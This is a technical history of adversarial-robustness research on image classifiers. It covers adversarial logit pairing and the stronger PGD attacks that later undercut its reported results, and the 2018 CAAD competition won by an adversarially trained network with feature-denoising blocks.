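Two of the contest's organisers, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, soon worked on defending against the white-box attacks that its rules had left out. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported an ImageNet network that kept 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack at a budget of 16/255, compared with less than 2% for earlier defences. Unlike TSAIL, the team computed its attacks through the whole defended network, but none of its ImageNet attacks took more than ten gradient steps. Later that year, two other groups ran attacks of hundreds of steps on models that the team had released and found little or no protection.

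### Adversarial training at ImageNet scale

The new method built on the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which had worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and had held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. No one yet knew whether this training would work on ImageNet. Kurakin and Goodfellow had already tried training on multi-step adversarial examples there without success, but their attacks had started from the original image instead of a random point near it.

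The amount of computation was one obstacle, so Kannan and colleagues spread the work over 53 machines with one graphics processor each. Fifty machines computed gradients on 32 images each, so every weight update used 1,600 images, and the other three were spares. The weights were updated synchronously, because asynchronous updates led to out-of-date gradients and poor results. Training took about six days.

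The team also changed the training loss. Mądry and colleagues had trained only on adversarial images, while Kannan and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and adversarial ones:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) ]

The first term is the worst-case loss from ordinary adversarial training. The second is the loss on unmodified images, which helps keep clean accuracy high. They called this "mixed-minibatch PGD" and found it worked better than the original form.

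The team used standard networks. For MNIST, it used LeNet, a small network for recognising digits. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it used RevNet-9, a relative of the ResNet that needs less memory and so allows larger batches. The main ImageNet network was Inception v3, with a ResNet-101 for comparison. The team later released two ResNet-50s, one for ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and one for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set with 200 classes.

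### Three penalties on the logits

Adversarial training teaches a network that a perturbed photograph of a cat is still a cat. It gives no hint that the perturbed photograph resembles the original more than it resembles any other cat. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) supplies that hint with a penalty on the difference between the two sets of logits. For a batch of m images xᵢ with adversarial versions x̃ᵢ, the loss is

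J + λ · (1/m) · Σ over i of ‖ f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ) ‖²

where J is the adversarial training loss, f(x) is the vector of logits for image x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues hoped that the penalty would push the network towards features that matter for the class, such as the position of a cat's ears, and away from the patterns that perturbations exploit.

To find out how much the pairing of clean and adversarial images mattered, the team also tried pairing clean images at random. This became clean logit pairing (CLP):

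J_clean + λ · (2/m) · Σ from i = 1 to m/2 of ‖ f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊ₘ⸝₂) ‖²

J_clean is the ordinary training loss, and the penalty compares each image in the first half of the batch with one in the second half. The two usually belong to different classes, so the penalty pulls together the scores of images such as a 3 and an 8, while J_clean pulls them apart. To the team's surprise, accuracy under attack rose sharply on MNIST and SVHN, although there is no obvious reason for this penalty to make a network robust.

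Kannan and colleagues suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, which stops the network from becoming overconfident. They tested the idea by penalising the size of the logits directly:

J_clean + λ · (the average over the batch of ‖ f(xᵢ) ‖)

The team called this logit squeezing. Neither CLP nor logit squeezing uses adversarial examples, so both need little more compute than ordinary training. Both methods worked best when the team also added Gaussian noise to the training images.

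The exact weight of the ALP penalty made little difference. On MNIST, any weight from about 0.2 to 1 worked better than adversarial training alone, and the team used 1. On SVHN, the team used 0.5 and found no benefit above 2. The released Tiny ImageNet model also used 0.5.

### How a network can reduce the penalty without becoming robust

Suppose that a network has three classes and that the first is correct. It gives a clean image the logits (4, 1, 0) and the adversarial version (2, 3, 0), so the attack has changed the answer from the first class to the second. The ALP penalty is the squared difference:

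(4 − 2)² + (1 − 3)² + (0 − 0)² = 8

If the network divides all its logits by 10, they become (0.4, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0), and the penalty drops a hundredfold to 0.08. The network still assigns the clean image to the first class and the adversarial image to the second, so the same perturbation still fools it.

Shrinking the logits raises the rest of the loss, because smaller logits mean less confidence in the correct class. In the example, the network's confidence on the clean image falls from 94% to 41%, and the combined classification loss on the two images rises from 1.41 to 1.95. But with λ = 0.5, the penalty falls from 4 to 0.04, so the total loss still drops from 5.41 to 1.99. A network could also reduce the penalty by becoming robust, but shrinking the logits is easier.

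Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, showed that this pressure is part of the formula. Writing a for the clean logits and b for the adversarial ones, the penalty expands to

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2 a·b + ‖b‖²

In the example this is 17 − 22 + 13 = 8. Only the middle term, −2 a·b, rewards similarity between the two sets of logits. The other two terms penalise their size, much as logit squeezing does.

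Summers and Dinneen then measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Adding ALP to adversarial training cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Replacing the pairing with a penalty on the size of the logits gave slightly more than half of ALP's improvement under a ten-step PGD attack. Adding this penalty on top of ALP made the network less robust.

Shrinking the logits would not by itself defeat PGD, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and dividing the logits by 10 leaves the direction that increases the loss much the same. A network trained with these penalties can still do well in a test because the penalties also change the shape of the loss around each image.

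### The reported results

For MNIST, Kannan and colleagues used the same attack as Mądry and colleagues, with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. For SVHN, they used ten steps of 3/255 and a budget of 12/255. The black-box column gives accuracy under transfer attacks.

| Dataset | Training | White-box | Black-box | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixed adversarial training | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
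| MNIST | The same with ALP | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 86.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | Mixed adversarial training | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
| SVHN | The same with ALP | 46.9% | 56.2% | 96.2% |
| SVHN | CLP | 39.1% | 55.8% | 95.5% |

ALP improved on adversarial training by two or three percentage points under white-box attack. The two methods that needed less computation came within seven points of it without training on adversarial examples. Adding Gaussian noise to the MNIST training images, with no penalty, raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to about 25%. Kannan and colleagues took this as a sign that other simple changes to training might also make networks more robust, but it could equally have meant that the attack was easy to disrupt.

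The gap was much larger on ImageNet. Here the team tried eight kinds of attack, with budgets up to 16/255, and reported each network's accuracy under the most damaging one.

| Training of Inception v3 | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | not given |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 47.1% |
| Mixed adversarial training | 3.9% | 36.5% |
| The same with ALP | 27.9% | 46.7% |

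The paper's table gives ALP's black-box accuracy as 46.7%, while its text gives 47.1% and calls the result a tie with ensemble adversarial training. The difference hardly matters, because the paper's main claim was the white-box figure, which it described as a twentyfold improvement on earlier work. ResNet-101 did slightly better under white-box attack, at 30.2%, but worse under black-box attack, at 36.0%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell to 72%.

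The ImageNet experiments used only targeted attacks, in both training and testing. Kannan and colleagues cited Athalye and colleagues' advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet, but that advice was for demonstrating attacks, not testing defences.

The attacks were also short, with at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by up to 20/255, enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget. But PGD starts from a random point, and the two edges of the budget are 32/255 apart, so a value that starts near one edge cannot reach the other in ten steps. Extra steps had done only a little more damage to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

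Kannan and colleagues also used an ALP network as a surrogate to build transfer attacks. These cut the accuracy of ensemble adversarial training, the basis of most of the leading defences in the 2017 contest, to 47.1%, from 66.6% under earlier transfer attacks. The surrogates for the earlier attacks had been trained with at most one or two steps of adversarial training, and the team suggested that multi-step training had made its own adversarial examples transfer better. This finding holds whether or not ALP is robust, because a successful attack is enough to show that the attacked model is vulnerable.

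### Up to 1,000 steps

The team published its code and some trained models in July 2018. That month, Engstrom and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had broken one of the models. They first ran the released evaluation program with 100 steps of PGD instead of the default 20, which lowered the accuracy considerably. They then wrote their own version of standard PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping earlier if it converged.

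At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the targeted attack left the ALP network with 0.6% accuracy and produced the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack left it with 0.1% accuracy. An undefended network also had about 0% accuracy at this budget, but the attack needed more steps to succeed on the ALP network.

Engstrom and colleagues offered three explanations. One concerns the clean images in the training loss. They reward the network for doing well on unmodified images, which is a different goal from resisting the worst case. In the form that Engstrom and colleagues analysed, the classification loss used clean images alone, and adversarial images came in only through the pairing penalty:

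min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · D( f(x), f(x + δ*) ) ]

where D measures the distance between the two sets of logits and δ* is the perturbation that the training attack found.

Another explanation is that training used targeted attacks, which search for the perturbation that best produces a particular wrong label rather than the one that most increases the loss on the correct label. The network learns to resist being pushed towards that label but may remain easier to push towards another wrong one.

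Their last explanation is the shape of the loss surface. They took a test image, changed it by varying amounts in two directions (along the sign of the gradient and along a random pattern), and plotted the loss at each point. The surface was fairly smooth for the ordinary network but sometimes bumpier for the ALP network, with a dip close around the original image. The bumps can slow or stop an attack that climbs in small steps before it reaches the higher loss further out, so ten steps may not be enough to get away from the dip. This is a mild kind of gradient masking, since plain PGD overcame it by running for longer.

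Kannan's team acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but replied that the figures in its paper came from other models, which it had not released and was still investigating. The 27.9% came from an Inception v3 using full-sized images, while Engstrom and colleagues had attacked a ResNet-50 using 64 × 64 images. The released model had also been trained on clean images with the pairing penalty, whereas the paper mainly recommended adding the penalty to adversarial training. The 0.6% result therefore did not strictly refute the 27.9%. But the 27.9% was only an upper bound from ten-step attacks, and outsiders could not test it with a stronger attack because the model was unreleased.

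Two members of the team later worked on better testing. Kurakin co-wrote the paper announcing the Adversarial Vision Challenge, a contest that used an ALP network as a baseline. Goodfellow co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) with, among others, Athalye, one of ALP's critics.

More attack steps do not weaken every defence. Summers and Dinneen compared three networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks of increasing length, at a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255). One used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 100% and spread the rest over the other classes. Like logit squeezing, label smoothing produces small logits, and this network too was trained without adversarial examples. The other two were trained only on adversarial images.

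| Training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, clean images | 49.4% | 41.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% |
| Adversarial training | 51.0% | 46.1% | 45.3% | 45.2% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 53.6% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 48.3% |

After five attack steps, label smoothing looked almost as robust as adversarial training and needed only a fraction of the computation, but most of its apparent robustness had gone after 1,000 steps. Both adversarially trained networks, including the one with ALP, lost almost no robustness after the twentieth step. The failure of the released ImageNet model therefore did not settle whether ALP could help when combined with full adversarial training.

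### Step size and restarts

In October 2018, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested all three penalties on three datasets in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. The original team had released no CLP or logit squeezing models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, along with several versions of ALP. They searched for the step size and number of steps that did the most damage, then repeated the attack from many random starting points.

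The table gives their results on MNIST, with a budget of 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale (0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale). "Half adversarial" means training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, as in the mixed loss of Kannan and colleagues, and "fully adversarial" means training on adversarial images only.

| Training on MNIST | Unmodified images | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
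|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean images with ALP | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Half adversarial | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Half adversarial with ALP | 98.3% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| Fully adversarial | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Fully adversarial with ALP | 98.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

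The usual attack on MNIST, in the third column, takes 40 steps of 2.55, which add up to 102, so it can't move a pixel value across the full width of the budget, 153. Steps of 50 can cross it in four steps and jump over small bumps in the loss instead of stopping on them. The larger and more numerous steps cut logit squeezing's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0% in a single run.

Repeating the attack did the rest. If a share p of the random starting points leads to a successful attack on some image, the chance that at least one of r runs succeeds is

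1 − (1 − p)^r

If only one starting point in a thousand leads to a successful attack, a single run succeeds 0.1% of the time. At least one of 100 runs succeeds 9.5% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always does. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of each of the 10,000 runs on individual images for the CLP network. For some images, nearly every run ended at a low loss and only a few ended above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Above that value, the correct class has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine digits must have a higher probability and the network misclassifies the image. Mądry and colleagues had found that the final losses on their own network clustered tightly, so a single run was a fair test of adversarial training but a poor test of CLP.

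A search of this kind takes two million gradient steps per image, 50,000 times as many as the usual attack. On the page for their code, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, Mosbach and his co-authors invited other researchers to find attacks that would break the same models with less computation.

On MNIST, SPSA, the attack that estimates slopes without computing gradients, left CLP with 44.8% accuracy and logit squeezing with 54.1%, far above the 4.1% and 5.0% under repeated PGD. Uesato and colleagues had used SPSA to expose defences whose gradients were useless. Here the gradients were correct, but following them led to one of many local peaks, and SPSA also climbs to the nearest peak. Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA only once per image, and repeated runs might have lowered accuracy further. A tester who ran PGD and SPSA once each and saw broadly similar results could have concluded that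 logit squeezing worked.

The other warning signs would not have helped much either. White-box attacks always lowered accuracy more than black-box ones in Kannan and colleagues' tables, as expected when gradients give the attacker useful information.

### What the penalties added to adversarial training

CLP and logit squeezing failed on every dataset, while ALP had more mixed results. On MNIST, ALP raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points with half adversarial training and lowered it by 2.3 points with fully adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about one point and neither difference means much. More strikingly, ALP on clean images alone reached 88.9%, as good as adversarial training. This network's loss surface had a local peak at the original image, yet the network withstood 10,000 restarts. An uneven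 loss surface is therefore a reason to attack harder, but it doesn't prove that a network is fragile.

On CIFAR-10, the budget was 16/255, twice the usual one, and accuracy was low for every network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unmodified images | 10 steps of 2, one run | 400 steps of 4, one run | 400 steps of 4, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLP | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
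| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean images with ALP | 71.5% | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 73.8% | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial with ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Fully adversarial with ALP | 65.7% | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing had the highest accuracy under the ten-step attack, well ahead of every adversarially trained network, but under the strongest attack only CLP and ordinary training did worse. ALP on clean images kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for half adversarial training. That gain may well be real, since it is larger than the sampling error and restarts hardly reduced it. Adding ALP to fully adversarial training again gave no improvement.

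Tiny ImageNet gave the closest comparison with the original claims, because Mosbach and colleagues could test a model that Kannan's team had trained. That model was trained first on the full ImageNet and then on Tiny ImageNet, which explains its much higher accuracy on unmodified images. Mosbach and colleagues trained the other networks from scratch. The budget was again 16/255. As in the original paper, the attacks were targeted, and in training they aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

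| Training on Tiny ImageNet | Unmodified images | 10 steps of 2, one run | 400 steps of 4, one run | 400 steps of 4, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| CLP | 48.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Clean images with ALP | 53.5% | 17.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Released ALP model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half adversarial | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
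| Half adversarial with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Fully adversarial with ALP | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model had the highest accuracy under the short attack, 31.8%, but only 3.6% under the long one. With fully adversarial training and no penalty, accuracy fell only from 25.5% to 16.3%. Adding ALP to this training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points, well within the sampling error, and lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 4.2 points.

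Half adversarial training with ALP, the recipe Kannan and colleagues had recommended, did better than the released model and kept 13.5% accuracy. ALP contributed 4.1 points of that. Under the ten-step attack, which was close to the original test, it added only 1.2 points, compared with 24 in the original ImageNet results. The datasets and networks differ, so this is not a direct replication. But half adversarial training alone did far better here than the 3.9% in the original paper, which suggests that some of ALP's apparent advantage on ImageNet came from a weak baseline.

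These experiments also bear on Engstrom and colleagues' explanations. As they had predicted, training with untargeted instead of targeted attacks raised the accuracy of half adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, from 9.4% to 17.9%. Leaving out the clean images also helped, but only with targeted training attacks, where accuracy rose from 9.4% to 16.3%. With untargeted attacks, it lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.5%, and the network classified only 19.6% of unmodified images correctly, apparently because it had failed to learn the task properly under such strong attacks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the clean images made almost no difference. Including clean images in the loss is therefore not a weakness in itself, and the choice of training attack seems to have mattered more.

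In this set of experiments, half adversarial training with untargeted attacks and ALP gave the highest accuracy under attack. It kept 20.1% accuracy under the strongest attack with random target classes, compared with 17.9% without ALP. When the attack aimed at the least likely class, accuracy was 22.2% with ALP and 15.5% without it. However, adding ALP lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 54.7% to 37.4%. The attacks were also all targeted, and an untargeted attack of the same strength would probably have reduced accuracy further.

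### What survives of logit pairing

These results do not support CLP or logit squeezing as white-box defences. ALP has a somewhat better record, since it can add a few points of accuracy when part of the training uses clean images, but the evidence that it helps fully adversarial training is weak. Summers and Dinneen found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.1 points under PGD with 1,000 steps, from 45.2% to 48.3%. Under SPSA, on a sample of 1,000 images, the gain was only 0.7 points, from 45.4% to 46.1%, which could easily be chance. They concluded that ALP was probably masking gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD did not reveal, though they believed some of the gain was real.

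They tried to improve the method by separating its two effects. They used one term to make the clean and adversarial predictions similar and another, with its own weight, to limit the size of the logits. They also used label smoothing and trained on blends of two images. The resulting network was 51.1% accurate under 1,000 steps of PGD and 47.9% under SPSA, but its accuracy on unmodified images was 68.5%, compared with 75.8% for adversarial training alone. Its advantage over adversarial training was again less than half as large under SPSA as under PGD.

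An ALP network was, however, steadier under ordinary disturbances. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested classifiers on short image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame, for example through noise, blur, weather effects or changes in size, and counted how often the predicted label changed between frames. A publicly available Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50 with ALP changed its label 41% less often than the comparison network. Smaller logits cannot explain this, since dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which one is the largest. Hendrycks and Dietterich accepted that attackers had bypassed ALP, but argued that this was no reason to dismiss it for other uses. Random noise and slight blurring are not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, so a network can handle them well and still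 fail against a deliberate attack.

Plain adversarial training replaced ALP as a defence. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ImageNet models, including a ResNet-50 with ALP that classified 49.0% of unmodified images correctly. A network with feature denoising layers and PGD adversarial training did best under white-box attack. ALP did not come first even though the main white-box tests used 20 steps, the same number as the default in the released code, which had made ALP look stronger than it was. Dong and colleagues also found that the better of two defences could change with the number of steps, so they advised researchers to plot accuracy against the number of steps as well as the size of the perturbation budget. For the released Tiny ImageNet model, such a plot would have shown accuracy still falling long after the tenth step.

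## 2018: feature denoising wins the CAAD competition

The hacking contest GeekPwn organised the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018 as a successor to the 2017 contest. CAAD kept the three tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. As in 2017, attackers had no access to the defences, and the test images were secret photographs in ImageNet's classes. Entrants could study and reuse the earlier winners' programs because the 2017 rules had required teams to publish them.

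Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) report in *CAAD 2018* that the attackers' budget was fixed at 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, twice the largest budget of 2017, and that the teams knew it in advance. Programs had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds, a fifth of the earlier time per image, though on a faster graphics processor.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The scoring also became much stricter. A defence earned credit for an image only if it correctly classified the versions made by all 48 attacks. In the notation of the 2017 scores, this is

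all(d) = (1/N) · Σ over k of min over a in A of [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Because this picks the most damaging attack separately for each image, the result can never be higher than the worst-case score of 2017.

Suppose that each of the 48 attacks fools a defence on 1% of the images. The defence's average and worst-case accuracy are then both 99%. Its all-or-nothing accuracy is also 99% if every attack fools it on the same images, but falls to 52% if each attack fools it on a different 1%, because 48% of the images are then lost. If the attacks succeed independently, the expected all-or-nothing accuracy is 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62%.

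The five best of more than 20 defences scored 50.6%, 40.8%, 8.6%, 3.6% and 0.6%. Xie, Wu and colleagues describe the winning defence in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* and report that many other entries scored below 1%, but they do not describe the runner-up's method. Cihang Xie, the first author, had also led the work on random resizing and padding, which came second in 2017 under the team name iyswim. GeekPwn held a separate live contest in which teams attacked and defended on stage. A team called IYSWIM won it, and TSAIL came third.

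### The third-placed defence and the attacks it faced

Sharma's team came third in defence and won both attack tracks. Most attackers in 2017 had computed gradients for each test image, and the new time limit left room for even fewer steps. For the untargeted track, the team used an adversarial transformation network, a neural network trained beforehand to turn clean images into adversarial ones, so that it only has to process each image once during the contest. They took a network that a 2017 entrant had trained against eight classifiers and doubled the perturbations it produced for a budget of 16.

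On 1,000 development images, this attack succeeded every time against TSAIL's guided denoiser and 99.9% of the time against the random resizing defence. The attack that won in 2017, cut from ten steps to seven to meet the time limit, succeeded 69.9% and 71.5% of the time, respectively. Another entrant's paper, *CAAD 2018: Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network*, reports second and third place in the untargeted track with networks of the same kind.

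The team's defence kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, reducing the 256 brightness levels to four, and then passed the image to five publicly available adversarially trained networks. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that this rounding would remove a perturbation of at most 32, but that is true only if the attacker ignores the rounding. The four levels are 64 apart, and a pixel value of 100 falls in the band from 64 to 127. An attacker who raises it to 132 moves it into the next band, which changes the network's input by 64, twice the original change. An attacker can move any value from 32 to 223 into a neighbouring band in this way.

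In the team's tests, the rounding defence kept 39.6% accuracy against the 2017 attack but only 2.0% against the team's own attack. Adding random noise to the input raised these figures to 44.2% and 23.8%. The team's attack made classifiers label most images "jigsaw puzzle", so the team changed the defence to return its second choice whenever that label came first. This raised accuracy against the attack to 42.0%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this improvement was possible only because they knew the attack perfectly. The finished defence kept more than 40% accuracy against each of the two strong attacks in their tests, but 8.6% against all 48 attacks in the contest.

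### How the denoising block works

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, also called channels. Each map is a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network has detected a particular pattern. Xie and colleagues compared the feature maps of clean and adversarial images in an ordinary ResNet-50. For a clean photograph of a digital clock, the map they show was active mostly around meaningful parts of the picture. For an adversarial version, which the network labelled "space heater", the map was also active in irrelevant areas.

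TSAIL's team had already found that perturbations grow as they pass through a classifier, and had tried to remove them from the image before classifying it. Xie and colleagues put the denoising step between the classifier's layers. Their evidence for "noise" in the feature maps is mostly visual. They found it hard to compare noise levels between networks because adding a denoising block and retraining changes the scale of all the features.

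A denoising block works in three steps:

1. It replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions in the map. This is called non-local means.
2. A 1 × 1 convolution mixes the channels at each position, using weights that the network learns in training.
3. A skip connection adds the result to the block's original input.

If xᵢ is the list of channel values at position i, the average in the first step is

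yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) · Σ over j of f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

where j runs over every position in the map, f decides how much position j counts towards the average for position i, and C(x) is a scaling factor. The best version of the block used

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / √d )

where θ and φ are learned transformations of the features and d is the number of channels. C(x) is the sum of all the weights for position i, so after scaling they add up to 1. Positions with similar transformed features get large weights, however far apart they are. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, calculate attention in the same way. A simpler version takes the dot product of xᵢ and xⱼ as the weight, divides by the number of positions and has nothing to learn in this step.

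Suppose a channel has the value 4 at one position, and the average for that position gives it a weight of 0.5 and two other positions 0.25 each. If the channel is also 4 at those two positions, the average is 4. If it is 0 at both, the average is 2. Averaging therefore preserves a pattern that appears in several similar places and shrinks an isolated activation.

With W as the 1 × 1 convolution, the whole block computes

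z = x + W·y

Averaging can also remove useful detail. The skip connection keeps the original features available, and W determines how much the averaged ones contribute.

The competition entry was a ResNeXt-101, a variant of ResNet that splits each block's computation among parallel paths, in this case 32. It had a denoising block after each of its 33 residual blocks. Unlike the 2017 winner, which averaged four classifiers, the entry used a single network and ran it once per image.

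### Adversarial training on 128 graphics processors

The whole network, including its denoising blocks, was trained adversarially. For each batch, the training program ran 30 steps of PGD with a step size of 1 and a budget of 16, half the contest's budget. The attack started from a random point within the budget in 80% of batches and from the clean image in the rest. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. The program then updated the weights using only the adversarial images, whereas Kannan and colleagues had mixed in equal numbers of clean ones.

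To make 30-step training practical, Xie and colleagues split each update's 4,096 images among 128 graphics processors, with 32 images on each. Training used label smoothing and ran for 110 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images, which took about 52 hours for a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks.

Every operation in the network is differentiable, and PGD computed gradients through the denoising blocks in both training and testing. TSAIL's team had not done this with its guided denoiser.

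### White-box results and what the blocks added

Xie and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at a budget of 16. The ten-step attack used a step size of 1.6, the longer attacks used a step size of 1, and all of them began from a random starting point. The attacks again targeted random classes, but an image counted as correct only if the network gave its true label.

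| Adversarially trained network | Unmodified images | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | not given | 49.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| Competition entry (ResNeXt-101) | not given | 56.0% | 40.4% | not given |

The paper's main comparison is between its model's 55.7% accuracy and the 27.9% that ALP had reached under ten attack steps. Most of that difference did not come from denoising, since the ResNet-101 without denoising blocks reached 49.7%. Xie and colleagues note that the networks and implementations differ. Their model's accuracy did not collapse under longer attacks of the same kind, as the released ALP model's did, and it fell little further between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

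Adversarial training supplied most of the robustness. An ordinary network keeps almost no accuracy under white-box attack at this budget, while adversarial training alone brought the ResNet-152 to 39.2% against a 2,000-step attack. The four denoising blocks added 3.4 points, as did using a ResNet-152 instead of a ResNet-101.

The denoising blocks improved accuracy under attack partly by making the network a better classifier in general. They raised accuracy by 3.0 points on unmodified images and by 3.4 points after 2,000 attack steps. After those steps, the ResNet-152 without blocks kept 63% of its original accuracy, and the one with blocks kept 65%. If both had kept 63%, the higher starting accuracy alone would have produced a little over half of the 3.4-point gain.

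The competition entry's results also show why accuracy against a ten-step attack is a poor guide. The entry did slightly better than the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks against ten-step attacks but 5.1 points worse against 100-step attacks, even though it had many more of these blocks. Xie and colleagues had trained it with slightly different settings, so the comparison does not show that the extra blocks reduced its accuracy.

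To test whether the denoising itself mattered, Xie and colleagues replaced the four blocks they had added to the ResNet-152 with alternatives. These included an ordinary residual block and a "null" block, which had the 1 × 1 convolution and skip connection but no averaging. They also tried simpler filters that took the mean, the median or a weighted average within a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every denoising filter did better than the null block, the ordinary residual block and the unmodified ResNet-152. The null block had as many learned weights as most of the filters, so the improvement did not come only from making the network larger.

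The denoising operation helped only when combined with a 1 × 1 convolution and a skip connection. Without the convolution, accuracy after 100 steps fell from 45.5% to 36.8%, below the 41.7% of the network with no blocks. Without the skip connection, the training loss did not go down.

When Xie and colleagues trained the ResNet-152 on clean images only, every version with the blocks came within 0.2 percentage points of the original network's 78.9% accuracy on clean images. They take this as a sign that the blocks help specifically against adversarial noise. But they did not report how these networks performed under attack, so the paper does not measure how much the blocks improve robustness without adversarial training.

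### The 2017 winner under the 2018 rules

Xie and colleagues also ran the five best attacks from 2017 against their own networks and against TSAIL's winning defence. They used ImageNet validation images, with the 2018 budget of 32 and all-or-nothing scoring.

| Defence | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| 2017 winner | 0.04% |
| 2017 winner, without the two attacks that hurt it most | 13.4% |
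| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | 43.1% |
| The same with four null blocks | 44.1% |
| The same with four denoising blocks, dot-product version | 46.2% |
| The same with four denoising blocks, best version | 46.4% |
| The same with a denoising block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The 2017 winner, TSAIL's denoiser, classified about 20 of the 50,000 images correctly against all five attacks, although it had averaged 95.3% in its own contest. The new test was harder because it used the best attacks of their year, allowed perturbations at least twice as large, and counted an image as wrong if any one attack succeeded. TSAIL had prepared its denoiser for perturbations of up to 16, but Xie and colleagues had also trained their networks at 16, and even the one without denoising blocks classified 43.1% of the images correctly.

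The denoising blocks again made a small difference. Four of them added 3.3 points, while null blocks added 1.0. The simpler local filters had helped under white-box attack, but here they reached between 43.6% and 44.4%, no better than the null blocks. Putting a denoising block after every residual block added 6.4 points. To make this network practical to train, Xie and colleagues reduced the number of positions that entered each average, because the full calculation compares almost ten million pairs of positions on a 56 × 56 feature map.

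These black-box scores depend on which surrogate networks the attackers used. The entrant who came second and third in the 2018 untargeted track used ten public networks. Some were ordinary classifiers and others had ensemble adversarial training, but none was trained on multi-step PGD attacks, as the winning defence was. Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network much more than attacks made with ordinary ones. Attackers with a surrogate more like the winning network would therefore probably have lowered its score below 50.6%.

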